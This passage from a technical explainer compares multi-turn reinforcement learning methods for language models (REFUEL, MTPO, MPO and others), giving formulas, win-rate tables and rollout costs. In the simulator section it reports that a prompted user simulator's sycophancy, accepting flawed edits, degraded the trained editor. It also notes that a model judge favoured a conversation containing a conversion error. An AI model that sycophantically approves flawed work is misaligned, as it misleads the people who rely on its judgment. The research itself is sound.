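A gap of 2 minimises the squared error and multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by about 7. The individual targets run from −3 to 7, and the average difference of 0.2 is about one standard error from zero. At this noise level, reaching two standard errors would take about 19 pairs.

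REFUEL finishes the conversation only once from each response, rather than collecting 19 pairs for one turn, so this turn might enter the dataset with a target of −3. The method relies on the network to average over similar turns in other conversations, as IPO does with single labels.

IPO can use the same pairs if a judge picks the better of the two finished conversations. Its derivation holds separately for each history, because a and a' are independent draws from the same policy. In the table, asking wins three comparisons out of five, so IPO's best gap at τ = 0.1 is 1. Unpredictable users bring the win rate closer to one half, which shrinks IPO's gap but not REFUEL's.

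### The guarantee and its assumptions

Gao and colleagues prove that after N rounds at least one of the policies comes close to any comparison policy π* that meets their conditions:

J(π*) − J(π_n) ≤ O(T·√(1/N) + T·√(C_s·C_a·ε))

J is the average final reward. The first assumption is that, in every round, the average squared error in predicting Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, a') is at most ε, measured on the current policy's own conversations. The second assumption, coverage, uses C_s to limit how much more often π* reaches any history than the current policy does, and C_a to limit how much more often it chooses any response.

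The fit assumption is weaker than the one behind standard results for policy gradient methods, because the network only has to predict the difference in reward between two responses. If both responses to a prompt earn a reward of 1, the correct prediction is 0, whereas a separate value network would have to learn the reward of 1.

Coverage is harder to achieve in long conversations because the probability ratios multiply across turns. If π* is twice as likely as the current policy to write each of the first four responses in a conversation, it is 16 times as likely to reach turn five with that history.

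The theorem has little bearing on an actual run. It assumes that training starts from a policy that chooses responses uniformly at random, and its first term has a hidden factor of √(ln Y), where Y is the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this factor is about 34. Gao and colleagues' main experiment had only two rounds.

### Results with a simulated user

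In that experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on conversations of up to five turns, starting from prompts in the UltraInteract dataset. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the user, and a reward model scored each finished conversation. Each round used about 64,000 conversations and took two hours of training on eight H100 chips. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations on 500 prompts with those of the original model.

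The baselines differ in where the histories come from and which turns they train on. All the baselines in the table sample fresh responses. "Any turn" means the method picks a turn at random and finishes both conversations, as REFUEL does.

| Method | Histories | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn | Recorded | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
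| DPO, any turn | Recorded | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO, last turn | Fresh | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL, last turn | Recorded | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, any turn | Recorded | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, last turn | Fresh | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | Fresh | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
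| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The policies trained on recorded histories got worse as the conversation went on, while REFUEL's policy did not. Of the DPO versions, the one that used both recorded responses and recorded histories did worst, with an average win rate of 45.8. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, but each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single win rate is weak evidence. At turn five, REFUEL and last-turn REBEL with fresh histories were level.

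The closest baseline to REFUEL is REBEL trained on any turn with recorded histories, since it uses the same loss and paired rollouts. REFUEL beat it by 4 to 6 points from the third turn on. But only 3% of the baseline's training conversations had five turns, compared with 20% of REFUEL's, so part of the gain may come from training on more long conversations. Resampling the recorded histories to an even spread of lengths would have separated the effect of length from the effect of using recorded histories.

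Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations. It led by 3 to 4 points at turns four and five, but the larger model was far ahead in the first two turns and had the higher average. The newer 8-billion-parameter Llama, with no training on this task, averaged only about a point less than REFUEL.

In a second experiment, the user's questions were taken from the dataset in advance, so they didn't depend on the model's answers. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model on HH and 79.6% on UltraInteract. Last-turn REBEL with fresh histories won 80.2% and 73.4%. REBEL on any turn with recorded histories won only 34.4% on UltraInteract. A score that far below 50% suggests some fault in the run beyond covariate shift, because a similar recipe had scored 54.2% with the simulated user.

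### What the simulator rewards

All the win rates in the table depend on a simulated user and a model judge. The simulator is Llama, prompted to pretend to be the user and write a one-sentence justification followed by the next question. Such a user always has another clear question and never gives up. The same simulator supplied the test conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how REFUEL would perform with real users.

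The judge's standard also matters, because the judge is told to choose the conversation a person would prefer and isn't given a correct answer. Gao and colleagues present one REFUEL conversation as an example of concise work with no redundant calculations, but the model converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

Wang and colleagues measured the effects of a poor simulator by training Gemma 3 4B with GRPO on document editing and mathematics tutoring. One simulator was a prompted Qwen2.5-7B, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on example conversations. Editing scores measure overlap with a target text, and tutoring scores are percentages of correct final answers.

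| Training | Editing | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

Training with the prompted simulator improved the tutor but left the editor worse than before any training. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the simulator's sycophancy, since accepting flawed edits trains the policy to treat them as good enough. Fine-tuning the simulator fixed this in their tests, although the example conversations came from a larger language model playing the user. The result therefore shows that a better simulator helps, but not how closely either simulator resembles a person.

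A simulator's errors also enter REFUEL's target directly. Paired rollouts give an unbiased estimate of future value only with respect to that simulator, so averaging over more rollouts cannot correct a bias in the simulator's replies.

### Preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL needs a numerical score for each conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead use a judge that only picks the better of two whole conversations. They argue that judging single turns can mislead. For example, asking the user for more details may look worse than answering at once, but a rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts.

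Their method, MTPO, extends the self-play game behind online IPO to whole conversations, with the KL terms summed over turns. To improve single turns, MTPO needs a value for each one:

Q(s_t, a) = average over conversations that continue from a of [p(ξ ≻ π) − τ·(KL at turn t and every later turn)]

Here p(ξ ≻ π) is the chance that the finished conversation beats a new one that the current policy generates from the beginning, rather than from s_t. A turn should lead to a conversation that beats other conversations, including those that never reached this point. Suppose a lesson has gone so badly that one reply would give a 12% chance of winning and another 10%. The difference in value is only 0.02, even if judges comparing the two continuations directly would clearly favour the first.

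MTPO then takes a limited step at every history, a technique called mirror descent:

π_(n+1)(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(τη)·π_n(a|s)^(1 − τη)·exp(η·Q(s, a))

The original reference keeps a share of each new reference, as in the stable version of repeated rounds, and the long-run regularisation strength is τ. Shani and colleagues prove that improving every history separately improves the whole conversation. With step sizes η = 2/(τ(n + 2)), the policy itself, rather than an average over rounds, converges to the game's unique Nash equilibrium:

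KL(π_equilibrium ‖ π_n) ≤ 32·T·B²/(τ²(n + 1))

where B limits the size of Q. The steps shrink over time, so the result holds even for cyclic preferences. It assumes exact values and a separately adjustable policy for each history, and it promises very slow progress. With five turns, τ = 0.1 and B = 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 16,000 rounds.

In practice, Shani and colleagues estimated the values with a second network and trained by policy gradient. Apart from the KL terms, a squared loss could use the same idea if engineers compared finished conversations with a third one, as REBEL does with responses, and sampled that third conversation from the beginning.

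They tested MTPO on small T5 models playing a teacher, while another model played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations per comparison. The table gives the percentage won by a variant of MTPO that samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference.

| Opponent | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
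| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| RLHF with rewards for single turns | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| RLHF with rewards for whole conversations | 71.2 | 86.1 |

The paper also reports this comparison with the two sides swapped, and that figure implies 93.1 rather than 95.1, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

One baseline is directly relevant to REFUEL. It finished the conversation from each of two responses and had the judge compare the results, but only once, before training. It did about as well as the baseline that judged single turns on their own, and MTPO without the mixture beat it in 60% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues attribute this result to the estimated values becoming wrong as the policy changes, which is a reason to repeat the rollouts in every round, as REFUEL does.

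The second task was to sell cars at high prices. MTPO with a learned preference model reached an average price score of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF with a learned reward model, even though the labels followed Bradley-Terry. Shani and colleagues say the main limits of their evidence are the small models and simulated environments.

### Judging each turn or learning its value

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, ask the judge for a verdict at every turn. A player's payoff is then its win rate summed over the conversation. Their practical method, MPO, samples several responses to one history and trains each with a squared loss:

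(log[π(a|s_t)/π_n(a|s_t)] − η·[Q(s_t, a) − (T − t + 1)/2])²

Q is the expected number of wins from turn t to the end, and (T − t + 1)/2 is its value if every remaining turn is a tie. This constant replaces log Z(s), as in SPPO. The variant OMPO predicts the opponent's next change by counting the latest opponent twice and subtracting the one before. In theory, this reduces the number of updates needed to reach an error of size e from order 1/e² to order 1/e. In small simulated games, OMPO needed about 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

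On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, MPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score from 6.22 to 6.74 out of 10, and OMPO raised it to 6.78. SPPO and DPO, which were trained on whole conversations, reached 6.58 and 6.36 in their best rounds, and DPO's score had fallen to 5.39 by its third round.

In these runs, Wu and colleagues used the judge's verdict on the current turn as the whole estimate of Q, without finishing the conversation. When they tried full rollouts, the win rate was slightly better in the first two rounds and about the same in the third, so rollouts may not be worth the extra computation for ordinary chat. The result is unlikely to carry over to tasks in which a good move looks bad at first, such as a seller's high opening price.

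Another way to avoid rollouts is to learn Q from logged conversations. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, consider a company that deploys a model, records real conversations for days or weeks, and then retrains the model. They learn Q by fitting a network to predict the final outcome from the history and the model's next turn, then use its predictions as the reward in ordinary single-turn training. If the new policy raises the average Q after every history, its expected outcome is at least as good as the old policy's from every starting point.

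The method needs no simulator during training, and the histories are only one deployment out of date. Its main weakness is that the learned Q is reliable only for the kinds of response that the deployed model tried. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model to vary its tone and length while collecting data, though the estimates then need correcting because a different policy produced the conversations. They report better results than single-turn and multi-turn baselines on six negotiation tasks in which the counterpart was another language model. They trained with GRPO, but Q(s, a) − Q(s, a') could also be the target in REFUEL's loss.

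*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) saves more by sampling conversations once, from a fixed reference policy. It weights each conversation by its reward, trains with a supervised loss, and reports results at least as good as those of multi-turn reinforcement learning. The conversation histories still come from the reference policy, so covariate shift should return if the trained policy moves far from it.

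### Branching in tool-using agents

Since late 2025, shared histories have become a common way to assign credit in agents that call tools. In *PORTool* (2025), several runs share their first steps and then branch into a tree. The method compares alternative tool calls at the same fork and adds a second signal from the result of the whole run. *TRACE* (2026) also assigns credit at the boundaries between tool calls, where new information reaches the agent. These methods use policy gradients, but two branches from the same fork form exactly the pair that REFUEL's squared loss needs.

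Final outcomes are still a noisy measure of how good a single step was. *PTGPO* (2026) points out that they can mix credit for an action with credit for later decisions. In REFUEL, the effect of later decisions averages out if the current policy makes them, but most of the noise remains with only one rollout per response. *PTGPO* groups runs that share a sequence of actions and divides the credit as the runs diverge.

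Two other methods choose their branches using hindsight. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) uses actions from successful runs to guide new branches, so that rare good steps appear more often. A guided branch is no longer a random draw from the policy, so *TreeHCA* (2026) derives weights that correct for the selection. Adding guided branches to REFUEL creates the same problem. Choosing the continuation of a response *a* for success inflates the estimate of *a*'s value, although *a* itself can be chosen differently without harm if the data still covers the policy's responses.

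### The cost of finishing conversations

The table counts the model turns that each method has to generate. A trajectory-level pair needs two complete conversations. REFUEL needs one complete conversation and, on average, a little over half of another. The last column gives the count for building a pair of finished conversations at every turn of one conversation.

| Turns per conversation | Trajectory-level pair | REFUEL pair at one random turn | REFUEL pairs at every turn |
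|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 15.5 | 65 |
| 30 | 60 | 45.5 | 495 |

A single REFUEL pair requires fewer generated responses than a trajectory-level pair, but it trains only one turn of each conversation. Covering every turn requires twice as many responses as a trajectory-level pair at 5 turns and about eight times as many at 30. Wu and colleagues judge each pair of responses immediately, which reduces the total at 30 turns to 60 responses, the same as for a trajectory-level pair. Trajectory-level pairs can also come from old logs, whereas REFUEL has to generate new conversations in every round.

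If the tools are predictable and a checker can score the final result, trajectory-level pairs are the better starting point. There is no bias from random replies to remove, and evidence from mathematics and coding agents supports using them. REFUEL's rollouts are worth running when replies are unpredictable, early turns affect later ones, and engineers have a simulator they trust. Before training, engineers can test the simulator with little effort by giving it some plainly bad answers and counting how often it accepts them. If it accepts many, logged conversations with real users and a learned Q are a safer source of targets.
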